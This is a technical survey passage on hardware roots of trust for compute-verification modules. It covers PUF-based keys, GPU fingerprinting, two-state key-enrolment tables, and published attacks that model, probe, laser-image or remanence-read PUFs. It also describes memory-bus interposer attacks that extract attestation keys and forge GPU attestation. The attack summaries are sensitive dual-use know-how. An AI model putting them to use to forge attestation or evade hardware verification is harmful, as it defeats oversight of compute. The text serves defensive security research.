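GPUs already contain large amounts of SRAM, so it might seem possible to add a PUF key without changing the chip. Van Aubel, Bernstein and Niederhagen (2015), in *Investigating SRAM PUFs in large CPUs and GPUs*, looked for usable start-up values in ordinary PC parts not sold as PUFs.

Their main test processor was an AMD E-350. They changed the Linux kernel to save the contents of certain registers as early as it could. The second core's registers held only zeros, while the first core's contained scraps of text such as "GNU core", apparently left by the bootloader. The researchers then tried earlier and earlier stages of start-up, but even the earliest gave no usable values from the registers or the cache.

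The researchers had better results with an Nvidia GTX 295 graphics card, where they could read enough memory in its start-up state to build a PUF, but they found none on a newer GPU. They point out that processor makers have good reasons to keep software from reading leftover data, whereas older GPUs often gave programmers direct access to their memory.

The same openness makes such a PUF unsuitable for a secret key. If the owner's software can read the start-up values, the owner can copy them. The values could still be used to tell one card from another, as long as nobody has a motive to cheat.

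On an H100, Nvidia's firmware clears the memory, registers and SRAM during the reset that switches confidential mode on or off. The SRAM cells are probably suitable for a PUF, since the error rates that Masoumian and colleagues measured on a 16 nm Nvidia chip are correctable. But only hardware or firmware under Nvidia's control could read the cells' power-up values before they are overwritten. A verification module from another maker would need its own PUF.

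In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) avoid using the memory. Their method makes parts of a GPU race to increase a shared counter and records the order in which the parts succeed. This order depends on small differences between chips and on a seed that the person checking the GPU supplies, so the method works like a strong PUF. They tested 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs from a cloud provider, with two seeds and ten runs each. A single run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs always did.

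This result is promising, but the test was small, and Tee and Happel have not yet established whether the fingerprints survive changes in temperature, a power cycle or years of use. They also want to combine the fingerprint with a measurement of the GPU's distance, which is difficult because each run takes about 2.9 seconds. An owner who made the run 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough for a signal to reach a GPU more than 4,000 km further away and return.

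The method also still needs an endorser. Somebody has to record each GPU's fingerprints before it is sold, and others have to believe the records. Those records must stay secret, because anyone who knows the right answer to a seed can give it without having the GPU. Two rival states could not safely share one set of records, so each would have to test every GPU with its own seeds. A list of public keys, by contrast, can be open to everyone.

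### A table for each state

Requiring more than one endorsement can limit a dishonest endorser. A draft specification from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that develops data-centre hardware, allows several organisations to certify the same device key. The device can store all their certificates, and whoever requests a report can ask for the one they trust.

Some Nvidia products already offer part of this. ConnectX-8 network cards have spare slots for customers' own certificates, according to Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. Nvidia supports only its own certificates on external roots of trust, which are separate security chips.

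A second certificate adds little if its issuer first saw the device after delivery. The draft, whose contributors include engineers from AMD, Google, Broadcom and Nvidia, acknowledges that a data-centre operator relies on the vendor's endorsement when it adds its own. It also points out a gap in the usual certificate request. The request is signed with the new key, which shows that the sender holds that key but not which device sent the request. The draft's solution is to add a signature by a key that has already been endorsed, in a new device's case by the vendor.

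States that don't trust the vendor must therefore have people present when the module first produces its public key. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each major bloc keep at least one person on site, and cameras running, at all times. Petrie and Aarne add in a footnote that each party monitoring manufacture could publish its own table of public keys for third parties to compare. They don't work out the details, but the idea is sound and easy to extend.

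Suppose states A and B both send staff to a production line that makes 1,000 modules. Each side connects its own reader to every module in turn, sends a nonce, checks the module's signature on it, and records the serial number and public key. The two sides then sign each other's record of that module, so both leave with a receipt. At the end, both publish their tables, and everyone agrees to accept a key only if it appears in both tables.

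If A now cheats when it publishes its table, the comparison exposes the discrepancy:

| What A does | What outsiders see | Immediate effect | Evidence that settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits a real module | An entry that only B lists | Nobody accepts the module's reports | A's signature on B's receipt |
| Adds the key of a software imitation | An entry that only A lists | Nobody accepts the imitation's reports | A has no receipt from B |
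| Swaps a module's key for one it controls | Two keys for the same serial number | Nobody accepts either key | A's signature on B's receipt, which shows the original key |

Without receipts, outsiders would know that somebody had lied but not who. They could ask the module to sign a new nonce and check which public key verifies the signature. But if A had the module, it could load its own key into another chip and present that chip instead, so a signature from the day of enrolment is better evidence.

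Outsiders should also look for the same public key under two serial numbers, and check that the number of entries matches the number of modules that left the line. Once both parties have published their tables, anyone can spot an extra module. Certificates are weaker here because nobody can tell from one certificate how many others its issuer has signed, and a thief who steals the signing keys can produce new certificates years later.

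If a key must be in both states' tables to be accepted, neither state alone can get an imitation accepted, but either can exclude a real module by leaving its key out. If one table is enough, either state can get an imitation accepted, but excluding a real module takes both. With n tables and a rule that at least k must list the key, it takes k dishonest parties to add a false key and n − k + 1 to exclude a real one. With five tables and a threshold of three, either takes three dishonest parties.

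Two rivals would do better to require both tables. A false key could hide a violation for years, whereas everyone notices at once when a real module disappears from a list, and the receipt shows who removed it. The parties need a similar rule for revocation, or one state could revoke its rival's modules at will. They must also repeat the enrolment if they later add their own random seeds to a module, because the seeds change its key pair.

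A third state with no staff at the factory has to assume that A and B are not working together. That is fairly safe if they are rivals but not if they are allies, so the observers should come from opposing blocs.

Comparing the tables can only expose a party that records something different from what the module sent. A could instead interfere before either side reads the key, for instance with a hidden device in the test socket that answers in the module's place. Both tables would then contain the same false key and would match. B can prevent this trick by connecting the modules to its own equipment and by requesting a signature from each one again when it arrives at the data centre.

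B has no such remedy if the fake is inside the module. A fab working for A could replace the PUF with a circuit whose output the fab can compute. That module would sign every nonce correctly, at the factory and at the data centre, and A would know its private key.

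## Predicting a PUF from its past answers

An outsider may also be able to predict the output of a genuine PUF. If the PUF answers challenges openly, anyone who records enough challenge-response pairs can try to train a program to predict the rest, which is called a modelling attack. The attacker can collect the pairs by listening in while someone else checks the chip or, with the chip in hand, by sending it challenges directly. A sufficiently accurate program can then impersonate the chip.

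### Why an arbiter PUF is easy to learn

In an arbiter PUF, two signals race through k stages, and each challenge bit determines whether they cross over at that stage. Let Dᵢ be the time difference between them after stage i. For a challenge bit bᵢ, let sᵢ = 1 − 2bᵢ, which is +1 when the bit is 0 and −1 when it is 1. Then

Dᵢ = sᵢDᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ

where aᵢ is pᵢ if the bit is 0 and qᵢ if it is 1. Both are fixed when the fab makes the chip. One formula covers both cases: aᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ)/2 + sᵢ(pᵢ − qᵢ)/2.

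Each later 1 in the challenge reverses the sign of whatever stage i added. To keep track of this, let xᵢ be the product of sᵢ and all the later s values. It is +1 if the challenge has an even number of 1s from position i onwards, and −1 if it has an odd number. Adding up the stages gives the final difference:

D = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ + wₖ₊₁

The weights depend only on the chip:

- w₁ = (p₁ − q₁)/2
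- wᵢ = (pᵢ₋₁ + qᵢ₋₁ + pᵢ − qᵢ)/2 for i from 2 to k
- wₖ₊₁ = (pₖ + qₖ)/2

The response is 1 if D is positive and 0 if it is negative. In the earlier three-stage example, p₁ = 3, p₂ = 2, q₂ = 1 and p₃ = −2. If the other two values are q₁ = 1 and q₃ = 0, the weights are 1, 2.5, 0.5 and −1. For the challenge 0, 1, 0, the x values are −1, −1 and 1, so D = −1 − 2.5 + 0.5 − 1 = −4, the same result as before.

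The attacker can work out every x from the challenge, so the only unknowns are the k + 1 weights, or 65 for a PUF with 64 stages. Each recorded pair gives the sign of one known combination of these weights, which rules out any weights that would produce the opposite sign.

Logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, can find suitable weights. It starts with arbitrary weights, treats 1/(1 + e^(−D)) as the probability of a 1, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the recorded responses more probable. For example, if a recorded response is 1 but the current weights give a 1 a probability of only 0.2, the method moves each weight a small step in the direction of its x value, in proportion to the shortfall of 0.8. For a single arbiter PUF, the problem is convex, meaning that it has no false optimum where the search could get stuck.

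Rührmair, Sehnke and colleagues (2010), in *Modeling Attacks on Physical Unclonable Functions*, tried this on simulated PUFs with an ordinary desktop computer. For a PUF with 64 stages, a model trained on 640 challenge-response pairs for a hundredth of a second predicted 95% of responses correctly. Accuracy rose to 99% with 2,555 pairs and to 99.9% with 18,050, which took 0.6 seconds of training. Doubling the number of stages roughly doubled the number of pairs needed for the same accuracy.

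An accuracy of 95% is already enough for an impostor, because heat and voltage changes cause about as many errors in a real chip.

*PUF Modeling Attacks on Simulated and Silicon Data*, a later paper by the same group, used more than four million pairs from real chips and got results very close to those from simulation. Real chips are noisy and follow the linear model only approximately, which could have made them harder to attack.

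### Combining several arbiters

The XOR arbiter PUF, proposed in 2007, was meant to prevent this. It sends the same challenge to several arbiter PUFs, called chains, and outputs only the XOR of their responses. If responses are written as +1 and −1, the output is the sign of the product of the chains' weighted sums.

The number of unknown weights grows only in proportion to the number of chains. However, the search can get stuck, so the attacker has to restart it from new random weights until it succeeds. With 64 stages and a target accuracy of 99%, Rührmair and colleagues needed 12,000 pairs and under four minutes for four chains. Five chains took 80,000 pairs and about two hours, and six took 200,000 pairs and 31 hours. They reported no successful attack on six chains of 128 stages.

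Combining chains with XOR makes a PUF much harder to model than adding stages does. According to a rule of thumb in the same paper, modelling one chain of k stages to an error rate of ε takes about 0.5(k + 1)/ε pairs. Modelling a single chain of 2,048 stages to 99% accuracy would therefore take only about 100,000 pairs. Eight XORed chains of 256 stages have about as many weights, but this attack could not model them.

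For some years many researchers believed that an XOR arbiter PUF with enough chains was secure. But adding chains makes the output noisier, because an error in any one chain flips it. If each chain is wrong 2% of the time, the output of eight chains is wrong 14% of the time, and that of 32 chains 36%.

Becker (2015), in *The Gap Between Promise and Reality*, used this noise to model the chains separately. The attack has four steps:

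1. Send each challenge several times and record how consistent the responses are.
2. Make up many sets of weights for a single chain. For each set, predict which challenges bring D close to zero, where noise can easily change the response.
3. Compare these predictions with the instability actually observed.
4. Keep the sets that match best, vary them slightly, and repeat.

Instability from the other chains weakens the match but doesn't hide it. The attacker can therefore find the chains one at a time, and the number of pairs needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of chains. In simulations with 128 stages, Becker modelled eight chains with 300,000 pairs and 32 chains with two million. The larger attack took 60 hours on 16 processor cores. Becker also combined the outputs of eight real PUFs, each of which already XORed four responses, and broke the result with 400,000 pairs.

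Those PUFs came from commercial RFID tags, sold for access control, payments and anti-counterfeiting. Ordinary logistic regression was enough to model a single tag. Four runs of the tag's protocol took 172 milliseconds and supplied 1,024 challenge-response pairs, from which a laptop built the model in about 40 seconds. The model predicted 85.8% of responses, close to the 87.5% that the tags themselves gave consistently. Becker loaded a model into a programmable card costing less than $25, and the test software for the tags accepted the card as genuine.

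Designers responded by making the chains steadier. Wisiol, Graebnitz and colleagues proved that majority voting within each chain can stabilise an XOR arbiter PUF with any number of chains. They wrote that no known attack using only challenges and responses could model their design in polynomial time, meaning without the effort growing explosively as the design gets larger.

Steadier chains slow down Becker's attack. When the error rate per chain fell from 2% to 0.2%, the attack on eight chains needed 2.5 million pairs instead of 300,000. But *Breaking XOR Arbiter PUFs with Chosen Challenge Attack* (2023) describes another attack on these PUFs, in which the attacker chooses the challenges.

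### Newer designs and newer attacks

Nguyen, Sahoo and colleagues designed the interpose PUF to resist both logistic regression and Becker's attack. It contains two XOR arbiter PUFs. The first receives the challenge and outputs one bit, which the chip inserts into the middle of the challenge for the second. Only the second PUF's output leaves the chip, so an attacker never sees the inserted bit.

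Fei, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks* that the design appeared in 2018 and was broken in 2020. The attack models the PUF's two parts separately. The attacker first guesses the inserted bits at random and uses these guesses to train a model of the second part. Half the guesses are wrong, so this model is poor, but for many challenges it indicates which inserted bit would explain the recorded response. The attacker trains a model of the first part on these bits, uses it to predict the inserted bits more accurately, and retrains the model of the second part with the new predictions. The attacker then repeats the process.

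Feed-forward PUFs have a similar history. They contain extra arbiters partway along the race, whose outputs control some of the later stages. Logistic regression worked only in simple cases, so Rührmair and colleagues used an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies the best candidate models, and modelled PUFs with up to ten of these feed-forward loops. Fei and colleagues report that a more complicated version from 2020 was broken in 2024.

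Neural networks have made many of these attacks more practical. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* says they greatly extended the range of XOR, feed-forward and interpose designs that attackers could model. A neural network can fit many kinds of relationship, so the attacker needs to know less about the circuit.

| Design | Attack | Pairs needed | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbiter, 64 stages | Logistic regression | 2,555 | 99% | Rührmair and colleagues |
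| XOR arbiter, 4 chains of 64 stages | Logistic regression | 12,000 | 99% | Rührmair and colleagues |
| XOR arbiter, 6 chains of 64 stages | Logistic regression | 200,000 | 99% | Rührmair and colleagues |
| Feed-forward, 64 stages, 8 loops | Evolutionary search | 50,000 | 99.5% in the best of 40 runs | Rührmair and colleagues |
| Commercial RFID tag | Logistic regression | 1,024 | 85.8% | Becker |
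| XOR arbiter, 8 chains of 128 stages | Unstable responses | 300,000 | 95.3% | Becker |
| XOR arbiter, 32 chains of 128 stages | Unstable responses | 2 million | 83.6% | Becker |

Every row except the RFID tag's comes from simulated PUFs. Collecting this much data is realistic, since Becker's equipment read more than 5,000 responses a second from a tag, and at that rate two million would take less than seven minutes.

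Fei and colleagues point out that a new design can look secure just because nobody has adapted an attack to it yet. Good scores for uniqueness and randomness are also weak evidence of security, since several broken designs had them. They propose measuring directly how much the known responses reveal about the others. They simulate at least a million random PUFs of one design, group those that agree on all the observed challenge-response pairs, and check how often the members of a group also agree on new challenges. In a small example with a three-stage arbiter PUF, three known responses raise the chance of guessing a fourth from 50% to just over 70%.

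This avoids depending on any particular learning program, but the grouping stops being practical after a few dozen observed pairs, because hardly any two of a million simulated PUFs still agree on all of them. The method in this form therefore cannot certify a design against an attacker with thousands of pairs. Fei and colleagues also applied it to the configurable tristate PUF, which switches between several types of circuit depending on the challenge. They put "secure" in quotation marks when describing its current status.

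Other recent designs use unusual materials. Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi list a 2025 nanowire PUF that the tested AI attacks predicted with less than 62% accuracy, and a 2026 on-chip optical PUF reported to resist modelling strongly. An impostor who is right only 62% of the time would fail a normal check, but that figure applies only to the attacks tested, and later ones may do better.

In *Physical Time-Lock Puzzles*, Sayadi, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe a scheme that forces people to wait for a particular chip to work through many challenges, so it needs a strong PUF that nobody can model. They write that designing a PUF immune to advanced modelling attacks remains an open problem, and they present their prototype only as a test of timing and error correction. A verification module that has to work for years should not depend on that problem being solved.

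### When helper data becomes training data

A weak PUF used for key generation avoids the problem because its bits never leave the chip. The attacker sees public keys and signatures, which reveal nothing useful about the PUF as long as the cryptography is secure. An attacker who learned a few SRAM bits still could not calculate the rest, because each cell has its own random mismatch.

Some designs, however, generate a key by sending many challenges to a PUF, such as an arbiter PUF. The responses stay inside the chip, but the challenges and the helper data are public. Strieder, Frisch and Pehl (2021) showed in *Machine Learning of Physical Unclonable Functions using Helper Data* that this public information can be enough to recover the key.

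Suppose the chip groups its responses in threes and uses a repetition code. The responses to three challenges are 0, 1 and 1, and the chip picks the codeword 111. The helper data is the XOR of the two, 100. The attacker doesn't know the codeword but knows that its three bits are equal, so any difference between two helper bits must come from the responses. Here the first two helper bits differ and the last two agree, so the attacker learns that the first two responses differ and the last two are the same.

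The attacker now has pairs of challenges labelled "same" or "different" and trains a neural network to predict the label for any other pair. The attacker then picks one challenge as a reference, assumes that its response is 0, and uses the network to compare every other challenge with it and so predict all the other responses. If the assumption was wrong, all the predictions are inverted, so the attacker tries both versions. The predictions contain mistakes, but the chip's own error-correcting code removes them, just as it removes noise.

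Strieder and colleagues tested this with a code that repeats each bit seven times. They first attacked a sum PUF, which adds up speed differences between pairs of ring oscillators and uses the challenge to choose the sign of each difference. 800 challenges and their helper bits left only one bit of the key unknown for a sum PUF with 128 oscillator pairs. A simulated arbiter PUF with 128 stages took about 2,000 challenges. A published design uses 1,778 responses for a single 128-bit key, so the public data for one key may be enough to break a sum PUF. The attack also worked on 1,302 sum PUFs built from oscillator speeds measured on 217 real chips.

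Such a key is weak because the PUF has too little min-entropy to offset what the helper data can reveal. With the seven-bit code, the helper data for 1,778 responses can reveal up to 1,524 bits. Delvaux proved that a 64-stage arbiter PUF has at most 197 bits of min-entropy in total, so the general bound would guarantee nothing about the key.

Several conditions have to hold for the attack to work:

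- The PUF produces many key bits from the same components, so that some responses help to predict others.
- The attacker can read the challenges and the helper data and knows which code the chip uses.
- The code is linear and creates simple relations between responses. Repetition codes are the worst, because each relation involves only two.
- There is enough public data. If the attacker can make the chip enrol again with new challenges, the supply grows each time.

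The attack's success depends heavily on the choice of code. Strieder and colleagues tested a short BCH code in which each relation they used involved four responses. Against a sum PUF with 64 oscillator pairs, they predicted only about 70% of responses with this code, compared with over 97% with a Reed-Muller code, another common type, even though they used more than seven times as many challenges with the BCH code. Choosing a better code makes the attack harder, but using a PUF whose bits come from separate components avoids it altogether.

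SRAM fits that description, and so do Sanctum's oscillator pairs. The helper data still reveals which SRAM cells in a group are equal, but it reveals nothing about the random mismatches in other groups. Shared patterns such as stripes could at most help an attacker work out whether certain cells tend toward 0 or 1.

The index-based method, which publishes the positions of reliable bits, is also risky with a PUF that accepts many challenges, because those positions reveal which responses are stable. Strieder and colleagues cite an earlier attack that recovered keys from this information. Becker used the same kind of information.

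### Checks that an owner could learn to pass

A verification module is exposed to this kind of prediction when its PUF is used to answer repeated authentication challenges. An inspector might record some of the module's responses at the factory and later request them again over the network. The data centre's owner could watch these checks or send other challenges to the module. If the module had a plain 64-stage arbiter PUF and each check used 256 responses, ten checks would provide about as many challenge-response pairs as Rührmair and colleagues needed to predict responses with 99% accuracy. The owner could then remove the module and have a computer answer instead.

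The GPU fingerprints of Tee and Happel also rely on challenges, and a GPU's owner can run an unlimited number of them. To forge a fingerprint, a program would have to predict the outcome of a race between parts of the GPU, which is a different problem from predicting an arbiter PUF. The owner's unlimited access is still a reason to test these fingerprints against machine learning before relying on them.

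The inspector's own records are also a weakness, as with the GPU fingerprints. The RFID tags store their delay parameters in encrypted form, so any reader with the right key can calculate the expected responses without a database. Becker notes that every such reader can also make a software copy of the tag, so the model is equivalent to a secret key shared by both sides. An inspector from a rival state who had such a model could answer in the module's place.

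One way to keep a strong PUF safe is to limit how many responses it ever gives. Strieder and colleagues consider this the only really secure defence, though it greatly reduces what the PUF can do. A strict limit might suit a single check when a module arrives from the factory, but not frequent checks over several years.

A module that signs its reports with a key from an SRAM PUF doesn't have these problems. It can answer any number of nonces without revealing a PUF bit, and inspectors need only its public key. But Rührmair and colleagues caution that weak PUFs are not necessarily more secure overall. An attacker who can probe the output of the SRAM cells can read the bits directly, with far fewer measurements than it would take to model a strong PUF by probing.

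## Reading the key out of the chip

The state that hosts a verification module can send it challenges, but it can also take the module to a laboratory, open it and spend months trying to recover the private key.

Many designers expect a PUF to withstand this because tampering should change its output. Bellemare writes that probing most PUFs should destroy their randomness and therefore the key. Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues reviewed the evidence in *Physical Vulnerabilities of Physically Unclonable Functions* (2014) and found that people "generally assumed and seldom verified" this property. They point out that an attacker can measure the differences between the transistors, read the PUF's output, or ignore the PUF and take the key from another part of the chip.

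### Measurements from outside

A side channel is information that a device unintentionally gives off as it runs, for example through its power consumption, radio emissions or timing. PUFs are hard to protect from such measurements because they have to produce the same secret at every start, so an attacker can restart the device thousands of times and average out the measurement noise.

A ring oscillator radiates weakly at its switching frequency. Anyone who can measure both frequencies in a pair, and tell which oscillator each belongs to, knows the PUF bit. *Physical Characterization of Arbiter PUFs*, by Tajik, Dietz and colleagues, cites an earlier electromagnetic attack on ring-oscillator PUFs that left the circuit intact. Sanctum's PUF bits all come from oscillator pairs, so a similar design would need protection against this kind of attack.

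The error-correcting decoder is another target because it works on the codeword C every time the chip starts. In the code-offset method the helper data W is public, so an attacker who learns C can compute the PUF reading as W ⊕ C. *Early RTL Analysis for SCA Vulnerability in Fuzzy Extractors* (2020) cites an experiment in which researchers obtained information about the key by measuring a BCH decoder's electromagnetic radiation from outside.

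Differential power analysis compares many measurements of a chip's power use with the values predicted from each guess at a small part of the secret. It works best when the chip combines a fixed secret with known data that changes. An attacker who can rewrite the helper data can supply that changing data, unless the chip checks a signature on the helper data before decoding.

Some decoders also take longer when there are more errors. *Early RTL Analysis for SCA Vulnerability in Fuzzy Extractors* considers an attacker who measures decoding time while deliberately disturbing the PUF. Suppose the attacker forces one cell to read 1. If decoding then takes longer, the disturbance has probably added an error, so the cell's proper value was 0. The paper proposes a way to check a circuit design for this weakness before manufacture.

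### Light through the back of the chip

Layers of metal wiring cover the front of a modern chip, so attackers often work from the back, where infrared light can pass through the silicon. They first grind much of that silicon away.

A transistor occasionally emits a photon when it switches. Tajik and colleagues used these photons to time the signals in an eight-stage arbiter PUF on a 180 nm programmable chip from Altera. A single photon gave the time only to within about 190 picoseconds, but averaging many photons reduced the uncertainty to 6 picoseconds. The equipment cost about €30,000.

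The researchers measured the total time a signal took to travel along different paths through the PUF, then used linear equations to relate these times to the delays in individual stages. The method needs about two measurements per stage, so a 64-stage PUF would take about 128, compared with the 2,555 challenge-response pairs that Rührmair and colleagues needed for a model with 99% accuracy. Because the attacker can time each chain directly, the method also works against XOR arbiter PUFs and when the responses never leave the chip.

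This was a small test on an old generation of chip. The researchers built the PUF themselves and left out the arbiter, so they worked out each response from the measured delays. But the PUF behaved the same after they opened and thinned the chip.

An attacker can use a laser to read the bits stored in SRAM. Heating a spot where silicon meets a metal contact creates a small voltage there. Whether this voltage changes the current through the chip depends on which nearby transistors are switched on, so scanning the laser across the memory and recording the current produces a picture of the stored bits.

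Nedospasov, Helfmeier and colleagues (2013), in *Invasive PUF Analysis*, captured about 500 bytes of start-up values in one scan of an ATmega328P, a microcontroller with features of roughly 600 nm. A scan of a newer chip, with features of about 300 nm, captured about 900 bytes. Even the smaller scan covers about 4,000 cells, three times as many as the key in the earlier example uses. Helfmeier and colleagues show a similar image from a 180 nm MSP430 microcontroller. The laser's wavelength was too long to show the layout of the cells, but the image still showed the full PUF response.

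The laser method requires the chip to be powered and its memory contents to stay unchanged during the scan. A module that erases its start-up values immediately after use is therefore harder to attack, but an attacker may be able to halt it before the values are erased. Nedospasov and colleagues halted an Infineon security chip and imaged its encryption unit's memory, which still held its contents.

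Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues (2013) physically copied an SRAM PUF. They used a focused ion beam, which can cut individual connections on a chip, to modify a second chip so that its memory started with the same values as the first. The two chips gave identical responses. According to the slides by Nedospasov and colleagues, the altered memory still worked normally.

The clone shows that this PUF is not physically unclonable, but the host of a verification module wouldn't need a clone, because the reading and the public helper data are enough to compute the key. A physical copy would be useful mainly if inspectors wanted to examine the chip itself.

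### Broken oxide under an electron microscope

The break in an oxide PUF is permanent, so an attacker can look for it when the chip is off. *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Oxide-Breakdown-Based PUF* (Saraza-Canflanca, Fodor and colleagues, 2024) showed that broken and intact transistors sometimes look different under an electron microscope, contrary to designers' earlier claims.

A commercial laboratory removed all the metal layers from one 28 nm chip with 1,504 PUF cells and scanned the cells with an electron beam. The beam charges parts of the surface, and a break in the oxide changes how the charge builds up, so the contacts of transistors with broken oxide usually look darker. Zonenberg and colleagues used the same effect to read antifuses.

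Some broken transistors looked brighter than some intact ones elsewhere on the chip. But each PUF bit depends on two neighbouring transistors, and comparing the two gave the right value for 1,503 of the 1,504 cells. The software also marked seven cells as doubtful, including the one it had got wrong, so an attacker would have to try at most 2⁷, or 128, candidates for the complete reading.

The attack requires at least two contacts in each cell, on the relevant parts of the transistors. A designer might be able to avoid this layout. Saraza-Canflanca and colleagues did not test the commercial quantum-tunnelling PUF, in which the two transistors share a terminal, so it is unclear whether the attack would work on it.

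None of these attacks on PUFs used a chip made on a process newer than 28 nm. Smaller cells are harder to separate with a laser, and the light from their neighbouring transistors is more likely to overlap. That gives current chips some protection, but a module has to resist the instruments a state will have at any point in the module's working life.

### What memory remembers

SRAM keeps its contents briefly after its power fails, an effect called data remanence. If the power returns quickly enough, some cells still hold their old values, while others have gone back to their usual start-up values.

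In *On the Effectiveness of the Remanence Decay Side-Channel to Clone Memory-based PUFs*, Oren, Sadeghi and Wachsmann used remanence decay to attack chips that overwrite their PUF memory with a known pattern after use. The attacker cuts the power for slightly longer each time and records how the chip behaves. At first the memory holds only the known pattern. Each longer cut lets a few more cells return to their start-up values, and the attacker works out which ones by testing guesses against the chip's behaviour.

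Researchers studied SRAM PUFs on two 65 nm chips. The memory lost its old contents after about 2 milliseconds without power. They lengthened the power cut by a microsecond at a time, so covering that range takes about 2,000 experiments. The attacker must control the supply voltage but doesn't have to open the chip.

The attack gets harder as more cells change between one experiment and the next. In tests by Oren and colleagues, up to about 4.85% of the memory changed. For a 64-cell PUF that is three cells, which can be chosen in only 41,664 ways. For the 1,275 cells in the earlier example it is about 62, with more than 2³⁵⁰ possible choices. Oren and colleagues say the attack succeeds against small PUFs with common laboratory equipment. A larger PUF would require much finer control of the power or a better search method.

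A module can avoid the problem by overwriting the PUF memory with random values instead of a known pattern. It can also block startup until the memory has been without power for long enough.

Memory can also retain information through ageing. Wear makes a cell more likely to start up with the opposite of the value it has held, so memory that has held a key for years may contain a faint inverted copy of it. A host could also write chosen values into the PUF memory and run the module hot to make certain cells unstable, then check whether the key fails more often.

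This would probably be slow, because the cells aged little in Wang and colleagues' two-year test, though heat and high voltage would speed it up. The PUF should have its own memory that other software cannot write to. Storing the inverted reading there counters normal ageing, but it is a poor choice for a module that an attacker has, because it gives the attacker plenty of time to read the secret with a laser.

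### Does opening the chip destroy the PUF?

The experiments contradict this claim for the most common PUFs:

| PUF | What the attackers did | What happened to the PUF |
|---|---|---|
| Arbiter, 180 nm | Thinned the chip and timed photons from the back | Its behaviour did not change |
| SRAM, 180 nm and older | Scanned the powered memory with a laser | The start-up values remained readable |
| Oxide breakdown, 28 nm | Removed all metal layers and used an electron microscope | The chip no longer worked, but 99.9% of the bits were readable |
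| SRAM, 65 nm | Cut the power briefly, without opening the chip | Nothing that would destroy it |

Helfmeier and colleagues report that an attacker can remove up to 99% of a chip's thickness without changing the response of an SRAM PUF. The response depends on mismatch between transistors, which occupy a very thin layer at the front of the chip. The rest of the silicon mostly provides mechanical support, so removing it has little effect on the mismatch.

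Reliability also conflicts with tamper evidence. Designers choose SRAM PUFs partly because their outputs change little with temperature and other outside influences, and add error correction to remove the remaining changes. This stability and error correction also help the key survive careful tampering. Helfmeier and colleagues make an exception for coating PUFs, which derive their secret from a protective layer over the chip. An attacker has to damage that layer to get through it, which changes the secret.

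SRAM has one advantage over fuses and broken oxide. The laser and remanence attacks work only if the chip can still power up, whereas an attacker can image a fuse or a broken oxide on a dead chip. An attacker who makes a mistake while preparing an SRAM chip may lose the key, and alarms inside the module may go off when the power comes on.

### The key in use

To sign a report, the chip must turn its tiny physical differences into bits. Petrie and Aarne note that these bits then travel along data buses (shared wires between parts of the chip) and sit in registers (small stores inside it). An attacker may be able to read them there with microscopic needles or a laser. Helfmeier and colleagues conclude that a PUF adds only "a layer of obfuscation" against an attacker who can do this.

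The attacker doesn't need to know which kind of PUF the chip has. Reading a 256-bit private key from a register is simpler than reading over a thousand PUF cells and reconstructing the key from them. Sanctum limits the opportunity by erasing the device's private key before starting any replaceable software. But the chip regenerates the key at every start, so the attacker can try again.

In *Autonomous Secure Remote Attestation* (2021), Van Dijk, Gurevin and colleagues expect any PUF response that a chip keeps reconstructing to leak eventually. They designed an attestation scheme to withstand an attacker who can see every bit the processor handles but cannot change what it does. The processor stores a separate signing key for each session, encrypted with the help of a strong PUF. Each signature uses only the part of a session key that the message selects. Even someone who has seen all the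 parts used so far cannot sign a different message.

In their simulations, a signature took a little under a second and occupied just over 8 kilobytes. Setting up 65,536 sessions, enough for a report every hour for seven years, would take about 15 hours and 8 gigabytes of storage, which a verification module could accommodate.

The assumptions are harder to meet. Nobody may observe the chip during setup, and the scheme needs a strong PUF that attackers can neither model nor measure from inside. Tajik and colleagues measured the kind of internal delays that must stay hidden. Van Dijk and colleagues acknowledge that a strong PUF of this kind may not exist. As a fallback, they suggest protecting a simpler PUF with extra hardware, but this works only if the attacker cannot see inside that hardware.

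### Keys taken from the memory bus

In 2025, researchers extracted attestation keys from current server processors without opening them. They monitored the memory bus, the wires that connect a processor to its separate memory modules.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe an attack on servers with DDR5, the current generation of server memory. They placed an interposer, a small circuit board that lets an attacker record memory traffic, between a memory module and its socket. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Their equipment, mostly bought second-hand, cost less than $1,000, and they built it with tweezers and simple soldering irons.

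The attacker also has to control the server's operating system, which the server's owner already does. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) quotes a report that calls this a three-minute attack.

The processors encrypt their memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An attacker who cannot decrypt a value can still recognise it when it appears again, which is enough to expose a signing key.

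To make a common type of elliptic-curve signature, called ECDSA, the processor picks a secret random number k and computes kG. The software first fills a table with small multiples of a point. It then works through k a few bits at a time and fetches the matching entry for each group of bits. By recognising the encrypted entries, the attacker learns which ones the software fetched, and so learns k. The signature contains two public numbers, r and s, with

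s = (h + rd)/k

where h is the hash of the message and d is the private key. (The arithmetic is modulo a fixed prime.) Once k is known, d is the only unknown left, and d = (sk − h)/r.

Chuang and colleagues recovered an Intel attestation key from a single signing operation on a machine with fully trusted, up-to-date status in Intel's attestation system. With the key, they could sign false reports for software that ran unprotected. They also passed the Nvidia GPU check while running the work unprotected, by presenting a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own. On AMD's newest server processors, they extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine, even though the signing software was written to take the same time regardless of the key.

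Two related attacks had appeared shortly before, both on the older DDR4 memory. WireTap used an interposer that also cost less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that the attack extracted an attestation key within 45 minutes. Battering RAM, by KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, extracted sensitive data from protected servers using a custom module that cost less than €50.

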